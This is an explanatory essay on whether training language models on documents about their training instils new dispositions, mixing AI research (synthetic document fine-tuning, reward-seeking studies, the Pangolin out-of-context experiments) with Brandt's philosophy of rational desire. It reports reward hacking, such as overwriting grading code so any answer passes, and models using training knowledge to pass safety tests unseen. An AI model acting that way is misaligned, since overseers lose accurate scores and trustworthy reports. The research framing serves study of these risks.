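# Language models acquiring new dispositions from documents about their own training

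## How documents enter a language model's training, and the question they raise

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a large amount of ordinary writing, then use other methods to train it to answer questions and carry out tasks as an assistant. Some of that writing may be about the model itself, including how similar systems behave, how their developers score them, and what their developers want them to value. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether such writing changes behaviour in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They took several models from the AI company Anthropic and trained them further on machine-written articles claiming that Claude, Anthropic's main model, games the scoring of its work whenever it can. The articles discussed this behaviour but gave no examples of it. In the largest of these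 models, the rate of gaming on a set of test tasks rose from 4.7% to 9.1%.

The effect is modest, since more than nine in ten responses still showed no gaming. But the model's behaviour shifted towards the behaviour in the articles, even though they only described it and gave no instruction or reward.

### The stages of training

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Every stage of training adjusts these same weights, but the stages use different text and different measures of success.

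Pretraining comes first. The training procedure runs through trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and at each position it nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability that the model gives that token after everything before it. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text but has no settled role. On the account that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give in *The Persona Selection Model*, it has learned to simulate many different characters.

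Midtraining keeps the same loss but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of documents. Most companies publish little about their training recipes, so Olmo 3, a family of models with public data and code, is a useful guide to the proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining, less than 2% as much, aimed at code, mathematics and question answering. The models then train on long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training for the larger Olmo model.

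Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start by collecting conversations that contain good replies and training the model to predict those replies (supervised fine-tuning). Many then train on pairs of replies, making the better reply more probable relative to the worse one (preference tuning). Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The grader may be a reward model, which is a second model that predicts human ratings, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct, as in Olmo 3's last stage. The term "grader" also covers whatever scores a model in a test. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as drawing out and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned in pretraining.

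Demonstrations come from outside the model, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own output. A behaviour the model never produces is never scored, so the tendencies a model has when reinforcement learning begins can affect what it learns.

### Where the documents go in

Text about AI enters pretraining data whether or not anyone plans it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Pretraining* that this data already contains extensive discussion of AI systems, and raise the worry that a model trained on mostly unflattering descriptions of AI will come to fit them.

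Developers can also add such text on purpose. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, define alignment midtraining as training a base model, generally before demonstrations and reinforcement learning, on documents that resemble pretraining text rather than conversations and contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence its later behaviour. In their experiments, they trained the model on a one-to-one mix of synthetic documents and ordinary pretraining text, then taught it to follow instructions, and finally fine-tuned it on the task of interest. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, write that Anthropic has applied similar methods to every production Claude model since Opus 4.5.

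Other researchers added the documents later. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its reinforcement learning. Adding documents at these stages is not equivalent to changing what the model saw in pretraining. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists one reason, which is that the documents can push a finished assistant back towards producing pretraining-style text.

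The point in training at which a model sees the documents matters for interpreting any result, because any training that follows might undo their effect. The 9.1% in the opening case was measured just after the model was trained on its documents, before any post-training.

### How to make the documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is further training on machine-written articles, papers and posts that present a chosen claim as true. The method varies little between research groups.

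Researchers begin with what Slocum and colleagues call a universe context, several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasoning and consequences. A bare claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, would leave open whether a year on Earth is still as long. The universe context settles such questions so that the documents do not contradict one another.

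A language model then breaks the description into single facts and expands each fact into documents, usually by first listing document types and then ideas for each type. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a study of models that recognise a test without saying so, started from 11 facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. This gave 33,000 ideas, and the generator wrote between one and ten documents for each. Højmark and colleagues used fewer documents, about 4,600 (10 million tokens) for each universe context. These include a company style guide, the transcript of an all-hands meeting, and a screencast script whose speaker claims that solutions using list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, pass 96% of code quality checks.

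Some groups add a round of revision. In the pipeline that Kutasov and colleagues describe, a fresh copy of Claude reviews each draft and rewrites it where necessary. In their instructions, they also ask for critical and neutral documents alongside favourable ones, and ban a list of names, including Chen and Sarah, that would otherwise recur throughout the collection.

The model is trained to predict the text of the finished documents, using the pretraining loss given above, with no question or reply involved. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag, excluded from the loss, in front of each synthetic document. Both steps discourage the model from bringing up the new claim in unrelated conversations. Højmark and colleagues left both out because they wanted the claim to affect the model's behavior on coding tasks that never mention it.

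All of this makes the chosen facts far more prominent than they would be in ordinary training data. Hu and colleagues say this is true of their own set-up, which trained the model on about 150 million tokens on a single theme at the end of pretraining.

### Dispositions, beliefs and rewards

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Glass, for example, has a disposition to shatter, though it has no desires. We can therefore describe a language model's dispositions without deciding whether it has desires.

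In studies of document training, a model "believes" a claim to the extent that the claim works in the model the way its other knowledge does. Slocum and colleagues look for three properties of this kind of belief. One of the false claims they use is that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

- *Generality*: the model uses the claim where it is only indirectly relevant, for example when writing the software for a smart oven.
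- *Robustness*: the model keeps to the claim after longer reasoning, or when a second model argues against it.
- *Internal representation*: the numbers that the model computes while processing the claim resemble those it computes for true statements.

Belief in this sense comes in degrees, and a model can pass one of these tests while failing another. This sense of belief doesn't require the model to have experiences.

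Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, the model is shown the code that will grade its Python exercise, and its answer can overwrite the test so that any solution passes. Reward-seeking is broader. Højmark and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They define it relative to a type of situation, since a model might take graders into account in coding tasks but hardly at all in casual chat.

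*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model may have learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped, which is reward hacking, without ever reasoning about the reward process, and a reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

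The definition of reward-seeking also deliberately covers both a model that pursues the grader's approval as an end in itself and one that pursues it only to avoid modification or to gain influence later. Only the first has what philosophers call an intrinsic desire for approval. Evidence that a model is reward-seeking does not show whether its desire for approval is intrinsic.

### Three kinds of document

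Documents about the model's behaviour describe how it or similar systems tend to act. Most of the articles in the opening case are of this kind.

Documents about the grader describe what the scoring process favours, but not how the model responds. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a model on descriptions of 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for replies that end by recommending films. Højmark and colleagues checked each of their universe contexts to keep the focus on what is rewarded rather than on models acting on it. If the documents showed models doing so, the trained model could imitate them, and a change in its behaviour would not be evidence of reward-seeking.

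Documents about values set out what the developer wants the model to value, and why. They often draw on a published statement such as *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on such documents after pretraining and before training on demonstrations. For a toy experiment, they wrote two statements of values that endorse the same cheese preferences. One explains them by a concern for affordability and the other by an attachment to American things.

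Real collections mix different kinds of document. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents built on the formula "Anthropic wants Claude to be like X" and others built on "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X", and their later collections combine many styles. The seven facts behind the opening case are also mixed. Some describe Claude's conduct, but one is that Anthropic's training environments are vulnerable to reward hacking, and another is that reward hacking is always the most efficient way to maximise reward. The rise from 4.7% to 9.1% could have come from the model imitating the conduct or from it acting on the information about how to get reward.

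Documents that describe a behavior can also demonstrate it. The default collection that Baines and colleagues used contained many explicit demonstrations of models following the rules in question, and Anthropic's includes short stories that narrate an AI's decisions and its reasons for them. A claim that a model changed "without examples" therefore needs to be checked separately for each collection.

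### The question

Some philosophical theories, here called information-based accounts, tie an agent's rational desires, or its good, to what it would want if it were fully informed. In Richard Brandt's version, a desire is rational if the agent would still have it after repeatedly and vividly considering the relevant facts. On these accounts, information should mainly remove desires. For example, someone who loathes dogs because of a false story should loathe them less after learning the truth. A desire that isn't based on a mistake should not weaken.

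Training on documents appears to give a model new dispositions. If information can create new desires as well as remove mistaken ones, then what an informed agent wants may depend on which facts it encountered, how often and in what order. The question of what it would want if fully informed might then have no single answer, or the answer might have no particular authority over the agent.

Whether the experiments support that conclusion depends on what changed in the model. It may have acquired a new disposition. It may instead have kept an old disposition and acted on a new belief. For example, a model that already pursued high scores would start to exploit its grader once it learned that the grader is exploitable. Or the documents may have changed only what the model says about itself or its training, and not how it behaves elsewhere. The second possibility is consistent with an information-based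 account, which predicts that better-informed agents will choose different means. A new disposition would count against that account only if it were enough like an intrinsic desire.

Information-based accounts concern accurate information, but the claim that Claude always games its rewards was false when Hu and colleagues had it written up. Training on the claim brought it slightly closer to the truth, but the resulting rate of 9.1% is far from "always". A philosopher could reasonably object that a model misled about itself doesn't show what an informed agent would want. This objection is much weaker for documents that accurately describe what a developer wants its model to value.

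## Desire extinction: Brandt's account of which desires survive the facts

Richard Brandt was an American moral philosopher who wanted ethics to rest on facts and logic alone. He set out his theory of desire in the paper "Rational Desires" (1969–70) and revised it in the book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In the book, he proposes replacing the word "good" with "rationally desired". According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt claimed that people could use the new phrase to make every identifiable point they make with "good", and also to raise questions for which "good" is too inflexible. Another attraction is that psychologists could, at least in principle, find out whether a given desire is rational.

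Much therefore depends on how Brandt defines a rational desire. In the short version, a rational desire is one that would survive the facts. This leaves out a clause in his 1979 definition that allows information to create desires as well as remove them.

### Which desires the test covers

Brandt's test is for intrinsic desires, meaning desires for a thing for its own sake. On his 1969–70 definition, a desire is intrinsic if it remains when the person puts out of mind what the thing would probably lead to and every other thought that goes beyond the bare concept of it. A wish to hear a favourite song is usually intrinsic, while a wish for money usually is not. Brandt treats aversions in the same way.

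Without this restriction the theory would be too easy to confirm. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, describes a naive investor who wants to buy shares in Megamotors, not knowing that they are about to crash. If a friend tells her about the crash, she will stop wanting the shares. But she wanted them only as a way to make money, and she still wants to make money. Her new belief and her existing desire for money explain the change without a theory of irrational desires.

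The history of a desire doesn't settle whether it is intrinsic. Hubin imagines someone who at first wanted to turn on taps only to get a cool drink, but has done it so often that she now wants to turn them on for no further reason.

Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, reads Brandt as treating a desire as a disposition to act that a thought activates. Most philosophers in the tradition of David Hume had treated it as a mental event that causes action. Brandt's version does not obviously require a feeling of longing, which makes it easier to apply to a machine. However, he also writes of dispositions to enjoy things, which are harder to apply to one.

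### The procedure

Brandt calls his test cognitive psychotherapy, a misleading name because the procedure needs no therapist and belongs to no school of therapy. He noticed that many clinical methods for changing behaviour confront the patient with facts and logic, and he kept only that part. A person goes through cognitive psychotherapy by repeatedly bringing relevant, available information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time.

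"Available" information is what scientists of the person's day accept, plus whatever is supported by publicly accessible evidence, including other people's reports about themselves. Brandt's informed agent is therefore not all-knowing, but does not rely on falsehoods that the evidence of the day would expose. Information is "relevant" if having it in mind would affect the desire.

Vividness means having the information at the centre of attention, in detail and without doubting it. Brandt knew that nobody can fully manage this, since someone choosing between several options, each with many possible outcomes, cannot hold them all in mind equally well. Piper quotes his advice to try to bring the outcomes and their probabilities to mind as vividly and equally as possible, and to accept that a finite mind will fall short.

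The information has to come up repeatedly because Brandt thinks of desires as learned responses, which seldom disappear after one contrary experience. For a similar reason, it has to come up when the person is thinking about what they desire. A drinker who reads about liver disease at breakfast may still want a drink that evening if the disease doesn't come to mind then.

Brandt also excludes certain influences from the procedure. The information must not get its force from the prestige of the person who gives it, or be put in evaluative language such as "disgusting" or "noble". There must be no extrinsic reward or punishment for changing, and no artificially induced feelings, such as the deep relaxation that some therapists use. Sennett explains that Brandt saw each of these as a way for someone else's values to enter. If a patient loses the desire to smoke because an admired doctor frowned,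 the change may have more to do with the doctor than with smoking. Because Brandt rules out reward, his procedure is closer to training a language model on documents than to reinforcement learning, though the match is still loose.

Sennett doubts that Brandt can separate the facts from other influences. Many of the therapies Brandt relied on combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, apparently because people absorb information better when relaxed, so evidence that these therapies work doesn't show that the facts would work alone. Sennett adds that vividness, repetition and good timing don't seem especially cognitive either, since a person can properly believe a fact without rehearsing it.

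Sennett supplies part of the answer to the second complaint. Repetition and vividness do not depend on anyone's prior values in the way that praise does, so Brandt's choice is principled. The first complaint is harder to answer. Brandt's general defence of his use of psychology was that he stated his generalisations openly, and that even if they needed revising, he would have shown how a better psychology could serve the same purpose. That is a reasonable research plan, but it leaves open how many desires facts alone can change.

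### How a desire fades

The learning theory behind the test comes from the study of conditioning. As Piper summarises it, people come to want most things by association. In classical conditioning, something neutral occurs with something pleasant until the person responds to the neutral thing as they did to the pleasant one. Aversions can form similarly, when the thought of something pleasant repeatedly occurs with something unpleasant. Someone who has learned to like one thing will also like similar things, and will like them more the more similar they are. Psychologists call this stimulus generalisation.

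Desires fade by the same sort of process, and Piper describes three ways this can happen. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing, and the person learns the opposite response. In inhibition, the pleasant thing stops appearing with the neutral thing, until the neutral thing no longer attracts the person. In discrimination, the person notices how the thing they want differs from the similar things that made it attractive. Discrimination matters most for Brandt's argument because a person can do it by thinking. Statements the person repeats to themselves act as stimuli. Brandt calls this self-stimulation, and the resulting fading of the desire is extinction.

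Brandt describes four kinds of desire that he expects to fade because they involve some mistake:

- Desires that depend on false beliefs. Piper's example is someone who wants to be a stockbroker to satisfy their parents' wish for their financial security, and then finds out that the parents care more about their happiness.
- Desires that come from advertising or the surrounding culture and not from experience of the thing itself, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that is in fact satisfying to do.
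- Desires and aversions that generalise from untypical examples, as when one bite leaves a person afraid of all dogs.
- Desires that early deprivation has exaggerated, such as a drive for wealth in someone who grew up poor.

The stockbroker is a slightly awkward example. If this person wants the job only to please their parents, the desire isn't intrinsic, and the case is like that of the Megamotors investor. Brandt's theory would apply if the person had later come to want the job for its own sake, as with the wish to turn on taps, so that the desire would outlast the false belief for a while.

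Piper illustrates the process with a child whose parents disapprove whenever the child plays, and sometimes punish the child for it. The child comes to associate playing with punishment and develops an aversion to play. The aversion spreads by stimulus generalisation to jokes, holidays and idle afternoons. The child grows into a joyless adult who avoids all of these for their own sake, without expecting punishment, so the aversion is now intrinsic. Piper says that Brandt would call it irrational, because it extends the link between play and punishment beyond the one household where it held.

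To put the aversion through cognitive psychotherapy, this adult would need to think about certain facts: their parents punished play, most people's parents do not, their parents are no longer in charge, and other adults who play come to no harm. The adult has to picture these facts in detail, many times, rather than assent to them once, and do so when an invitation to play has just brought on the old discomfort. Nobody may praise the adult for loosening up or call the aversion silly. Each time, the adult thinks of play without thinking of punishment, and notices how today's invitation differs from the situations of childhood. If Brandt's psychology is right, the discomfort weakens. Any aversion that remains, perhaps because the adult finds games dull, is rational by his definition.

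### Desires that information produces

The 1969–70 paper defines an irrational desire as one that would not survive vivid awareness of things the person could know, and a rational desire as any other. Under those definitions, facts can only be used to sort desires the person already has. Brandt's wider 1979 definition calls a desire rational if it "would survive or be produced by careful cognitive psychotherapy for that ...". A few lines later, as Piper quotes him, he adds that a rational desire "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth".

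Brandt needed the extra clause because people can be ignorant of things they would like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Eating some would benefit this person, but a theory based only on existing desires could not account for that benefit.

The clause doesn't limit how many desires information may create or what they may be for, so a desire created by information does not by itself refute Brandt's theory. Sennett points out that the older idea remains, because later in the book Brandt again defines rational desires in terms of irrational ones. Brandt's four types of mistake also all concern desires that should weaken or disappear. So the theory mainly describes information removing desires, although its definition also allows information to create them.

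Learning facts can give someone a new desire without giving her a new intrinsic desire. In Hubin's example, someone who likes pleasure learns through cognitive psychotherapy that skydiving would give her a lot of it, and she comes to want to skydive. This desire derives from her old desire for pleasure and her new belief about skydiving. Brandt's learning theory suggests how she might also acquire an intrinsic desire to skydive. If she thinks of skydiving and the thrill together often enough, skydiving may become attractive in itself. Even then, the new desire would have grown out of something she already liked.

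Hubin then considers new desires that do not derive from any existing one. Vivid awareness of the facts might set up an electrochemical state in the brain that causes bizarre and unrelated desires, or that ends the person's capacity to desire anything. The facts would have "produced" the new desires, but nobody would conclude that the person now has good reason to act on them. Hubin concludes that Brandt asks the wrong question, because what matters is whether a desire *should* survive or arise, not whether it *would*.

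Brandt has a partial answer to the bizarre cases, which is to require that the content of the information cause the change in desire. If a man went through the multiplication tables every time he thought of having a martini, he might lose the taste for martinis, but this would not show that arithmetic is relevant to martinis. The requirement rules out the electrochemical accident for the same reason. Hubin calls qualifications of this sort seemingly ad hoc. That seems a little harsh, since the restriction follows from the idea that desires should be criticised using facts and not mere mental exercise. But Brandt still has to explain when the content of a thought causes an effect, and learning by association makes that hard to do.

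Brandt also tried to explain why anyone should care whether their desires are rational. He argued that people prefer rational desires because they find inconsistency among their attitudes uncomfortable and because irrational desires tend to make them less happy. He admitted that this gives no reason to someone who cares about neither happiness nor this discomfort. Hubin takes the admission to mean that Brandt's case rests on desires most people already have and gives no independent ground for dismissing a desire that fails the test.

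### What Railton, Lewis and Smith ask instead

Brandt's is one of several information-based accounts of a person's good. Sobel also counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton among their proponents, and lists comparable theories of reasons for action by David Lewis and Michael Smith. The theories differ in what they require of the informed agent, and therefore in what they imply about a new desire.

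In "Facts and Values" (1986), Railton treats the informed agent as an adviser, so that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual, less informed self to want. For example, someone who knew a city perfectly would not need a map, but would want their less informed self to carry one. If full information gave the adviser a strange new taste, its object would be good for the actual person only if the adviser also wanted the actual person to want it.

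In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), Lewis proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to want to want it, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Wanting to want something is a second-order desire. Imaginative acquaintance includes a grasp of what it would be like to have the thing, as well as knowledge of the facts about it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving gone does not value the drug in this sense. Sobel mentions Smith's objection to this kind of approach, that a theory in Hume's tradition has no good reason to prefer second-order desires to whichever desire is strongest.

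In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith requires the ideal agent to deliberate correctly as well as to have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. Deliberating correctly includes revising one's desires until they form a more coherent and unified set, which can mean adding a general desire that makes sense of several particular ones. Smith also expects fully rational agents to converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If two well-informed agents wanted different things because they had read the facts in a different order, that would be a problem for Smith. Brandt could accept it, because he asks only what a particular person would desire.

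All of these theories have to explain why informed desires should count for more than actual ones. David Enoch has argued that they can't, and Sobel sets out the argument. Putting fresh batteries in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch itself determined the time, any reading would be right and fresh batteries would be pointless. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, there seems to be no reason to improve those desires first.

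Sobel replies that the information is meant to show the person what an option would really be like. For example, a fair test of someone's favourite ice cream would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, even though nobody thinks there is a correct answer apart from what they like. This seems a good reply, but it also favours some facts over others, because it gives weight to desires that reflect a better understanding of the thing desired. Facts about where a desire came from don't obviously improve that understanding.

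### Who decides which facts are relevant

Piper's main objection is to Brandt's definition of relevant information, which counts information as relevant to a desire when it would affect that desire. Piper argues that this makes the theory circular and means it can't be used to criticise the people who most need criticism. Suppose someone wants to drink themselves into oblivion, and reading what alcohol does to the liver doesn't change the desire. The medical facts are then irrelevant by definition, even if everyone else thinks they matter. If no fact would affect the desire, it is rational on Brandt's theory, whatever it is a desire for.

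Piper traces the problem to a choice between two readings of the test, which she compares to two readings of John Stuart Mill on the higher pleasures. On the "elite" reading, a desire survives because an informed person sees that it is rational. On the "democratic" reading, a desire is rational because it survives, whatever the cause. Piper says that Mill takes the elite reading of his own test and Brandt the democratic reading of his. Brandt does so to keep values out of the definition, but as a result he cannot say which facts a person ought to take seriously.

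The martini example doesn't answer Piper's complaint, because it excludes facts that affect a desire in the wrong way, and Piper is concerned with facts that ought to affect a desire but don't. A better reply uses a distinction of Brandt's that Hubin reports. An action is rational "to a first approximation" if the person would do it given all their current desires and the best possible beliefs. Most people who want to drink themselves into oblivion also want other things, such as to see their children grow up. Even if their desire to drink passes his test, Brandt can tell them that drinking is irrational given everything else they want, but he can't say this to someone who wants only oblivion.

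### Desires that will not move

Brandt noticed that some desires will resist the procedure because people learned them so early and so firmly. He accepted the consequence: "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. It implies that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger has a rational desire to eat, and that an alcoholic who has lost family, friends and job has a rational desire to keep drinking. These look like paradigm cases of irrationality. Insisting that such people can't really have appreciated the facts would be speculation, or would assume the point in dispute.

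The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* raises a similar problem with Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. He accepts that the information is useless and interests nobody, and he makes no logical error, but he still wants to count. It is hard to believe that satisfying this desire makes his life go better merely because it has survived the facts.

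Brandt classes every intrinsic desire as either rational or irrational, and gives no argument for leaving out desires that are neither. Sennett thinks this is part of the problem. He suggests calling a desire irrational if cognitive psychotherapy would alter it, rational if the procedure would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the procedure would have no effect. The compulsive eater's desire would then be non-rational, which seems closer to the truth.

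Brandt could reply that he never meant "rational" as praise. He calls a desire rational when facts and logic have influenced it as much as they can and give no further grounds for criticizing it, and he says that lacking such a desire need not be irrational. On this reading, the dispute with Sennett is partly about the word "rational". But the weaker the meaning of "rational", the less plausible it is that "rationally desired" can replace "good". Sennett's three-way division is also more useful for describing an experiment, because it distinguishes a desire that information strengthened from one that it left unchanged.

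The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Sennett cites, would let the procedure use more powerful techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. But someone would have to decide which desires are clearly mistaken, and Brandt designed the test to avoid relying on that kind of judgement.

Sennett's deeper objection is that facts are only one of many things that change desires, along with drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis. Brandt infers from the influence of facts that desires are answerable to facts, but a behaviourist could equally infer from the influence of conditioning that desires are only conditioned responses. Drugs can change beliefs too, but only by disrupting the way beliefs normally form, whereas Sennett sees no ready argument that facts are the normal way to form a desire. The objection makes it especially awkward to apply Brandt's account to language models, because training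 on text and training with reward both adjust the same weights.

### Vividness and the way a fact is put

Allan Gibbard discusses Brandt's theory in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) and questions whether thinking vividly about the facts makes a person more rational. Vivid thoughts can overwhelm people as well as inform them. He has in mind cases like that of an honest official who turns down bribes without much thought. If the official pictured in detail everything the money would buy, the temptation might become too strong, but it would be odd to conclude that the official's honesty had been irrational.

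Hubin's examples support the same point. Someone who would like tripe for dinner might lose the desire after dwelling on where tripe comes from. Someone might no longer want to spend their life with a partner if they knew every thought the partner had ever had. In both cases, thinking about the facts removes the desire without correcting a mistake, perhaps because of squeamishness or insecurity.

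Brandt's best reply is probably that the official should also picture, just as vividly, the trial, the disgrace and the people the bribe would cheat. That would deal with many such cases, and Brandt does ask for equal vividness when someone weighs up options. It helps less with the tripe, where there may be no equally gripping fact on the other side.

David Velleman raises a related difficulty in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988). A person can represent the same fact in different ways, and which way they use can affect what they want. For example, a patient might learn that an operation is usually safe by reading a percentage, watching a film of the surgery, or hearing from someone who recovered, and might want the operation after one of these but not after another. Brandt says that the information must be ideally vivid, but this doesn't determine whether to use words or pictures, or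 which words. There may therefore be no single answer to what the patient would want if informed.

One response is to go through all the representations, but there is no obvious end to them, and the order might matter. A better response, which comes from Sobel's account of what information is for, is to use the representation that most accurately conveys what the option would be like. For ice cream, that means tasting it. It is much less clear which representation is most accurate for a fact about how something came about, such as how a person acquired an ambition. Anyone who tries to inform an agent by writing thousands of articles about a single fact is also choosing, in each article, how to represent it.

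### What the theory predicts for an agent told how its desires arose

According to Piper, Brandt's basic idea is that a desire is rational if it survives when the person reflects on its origins and carefully distinguishes it from similar desires. If that is right, telling an agent where its desires came from should be a central case for the theory.

Brandt saw that this might make nearly every learned desire irrational, because almost every liking comes from some association, and almost any association looks accidental once a person examines it. In a passage that Piper quotes, he worried that affection for one's mother and a liking for Christmas carols might turn out to be irrational. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it", so coming from conditioning does not by itself count against a desire.

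Piper objects that Brandt cannot separate desires that would actually fade from those that could conceivably fade, because both descriptions concern what happens in imagined conditions. This seems wrong. A steel cup could conceivably shatter if dropped, but a wine glass would, and that difference is real even if nobody drops either. She is more convincing when she says that if Brandt wants to keep in touch with reality, he has to wait and see which desires fade. He then can't say in advance which desires are rational.

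Brandt's learning theory still gives some guidance. Suppose an adult who always tries to stay quiet in company learns that this began in childhood, when tired parents praised silence. If the praise reflected nothing about how most people feel about talkative guests, the desire generalises from an untypical example, and it should weaken once the adult has thought about this often and vividly enough. If most people really do enjoy quiet company, the same history reveals no mistake, and the desire should stay about as strong. If the habit is too old to shift, the desire will persist and count as rational anyway. A false story about the parents would not be a proper test, because it isn't available information in Brandt's sense.

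Piper doubts that even the mistaken desires would fade. Someone who wants to be rich and thinks back on a poor childhood may come to want wealth more, because the memory gives them a reason to congratulate themselves. Or the desire may be so much a part of their character that reflection will not remove it. She thinks Brandt would need to say much more about how verbal information connects with emotion and memory before anyone could expect reflection to have the effect he describes.

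Brandt's theory gives less guidance about agents who learn of a desire they were meant to have but don't. Suppose someone hears that their upbringing was meant to make them love music, and it did not. They learn nothing new about what music is like. On Brandt's learning theory, they should come to want music only if the news leads them to connect it with something they already like, such as pleasing their parents or being true to their upbringing. If they began to love music for its own sake without such a connection, the "produced by" clause would still make the new desire rational, provided the content of the news had produced it. But the learning theory would not explain where the desire came from. A language model that reads about the values its developers meant it to have, before it has them, is in much the same position.

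## Out-of-context reasoning: how a model comes to act on facts it read in training

Language models sometimes take up a behaviour after training only on a description of it. In the standard example, from *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about a fictitious chatbot called Pangolin, such as "The Pangolin AI answers in German", but included no German replies. They then asked the models, in English, how Pangolin would answer a question about the weather. The question didn't mention German, so a model that replied in German must have learned to do so from its training documents.

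A model could produce the same German reply in two more ordinary ways: by following an instruction in the prompt to answer in German, or by recalling a German answer to the same question from its training data. In out-of-context reasoning, the model has neither the instruction nor the example. It acts on a fact from training that does not appear in the prompt, and it has to work out what acting on that fact involves.

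Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines the term slightly differently, as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the model's context. Under either definition, a model that writes out "I am Pangolin, so I should answer in German" before replying has made the task much easier. Berglund and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the model answered straight away. They worried that a model that had read a paper about a safety test might use what it had read to pass, and that nobody would notice if it never wrote down its reasoning.

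### Pangolin and six other chatbots

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots for their main test. Besides Pangolin, these included Aardvark, which gives a country's international calling code; Raccoon, which gives the opposite of an adjective; and Quokka, which answers every question with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. They first trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on a single description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times, and then asked it 100 questions under each chatbot's name. It gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before the training. The researchers attributed this small difference to noise in the marking.

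Rewording the descriptions raised accuracy to 17%. ChatGPT wrote 300 versions of each description, including "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the team checked that none contained an example of a chatbot doing its task. Adding 50 sample conversations for each of three other chatbots, whose tasks were not part of the test, raised accuracy to about 37%, but the same conversations had no effect without the rewording.

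Berglund and colleagues did not establish why rewording helps, but one of their findings suggests a reason. Training a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not make it more likely to produce his name after the words "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". The model learns the fact in only one direction, from the name to the description. Three hundred rewordings present a fact in many orders and settings, so one of them is more likely to match the way the model later has to use it. This may be part of why researchers who make synthetic documents write thousands of different ones.

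Results varied widely between tasks. With rewording and sample conversations, the largest GPT-3 model gave Quokka's fixed sentence every time and the right opposite about 70% of the time, but it never answered in German. LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model from Meta, answered in German 9% of the time. GPT-3's average also ranged from 5% to 42% across seven wordings of the question.

In most failures, the model had learned what the chatbot does but did not act on it. Even the smallest models learned to state each chatbot's behavior when asked in a new way, and increasing model size mainly improved their ability to carry it out. The models also did better when the description was in the prompt, and this advantage was larger for the largest GPT-3 model than for the second-largest. So a model that can report a fact about a chatbot may still not behave accordingly. Similarly, a model could recite its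 developer's intentions for it without acting on them.

In a harder version, the prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant" instead of naming the chatbot. The model had to combine one document linking the company Latent to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9%. Oddly, the German task was the easiest in this version. With one prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the test questions, although the largest of them had never done so in the simpler version. Because results differed between prompts, any single percentage from these experiments is hard to rely on.

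These figures show that descriptions alone can change what a model does. They are otherwise mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is a 2020 model that was not trained as an assistant.

### Which documents a model trusts

Real training data contains conflicting accounts of the same thing. To test whether models favour the more reliable source, Berglund and colleagues described each of 60 chatbots under the headings of two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave different accounts of the chatbot's task. For 40 of the chatbots, they also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the outlets. They then asked GPT-3 about the other 20.

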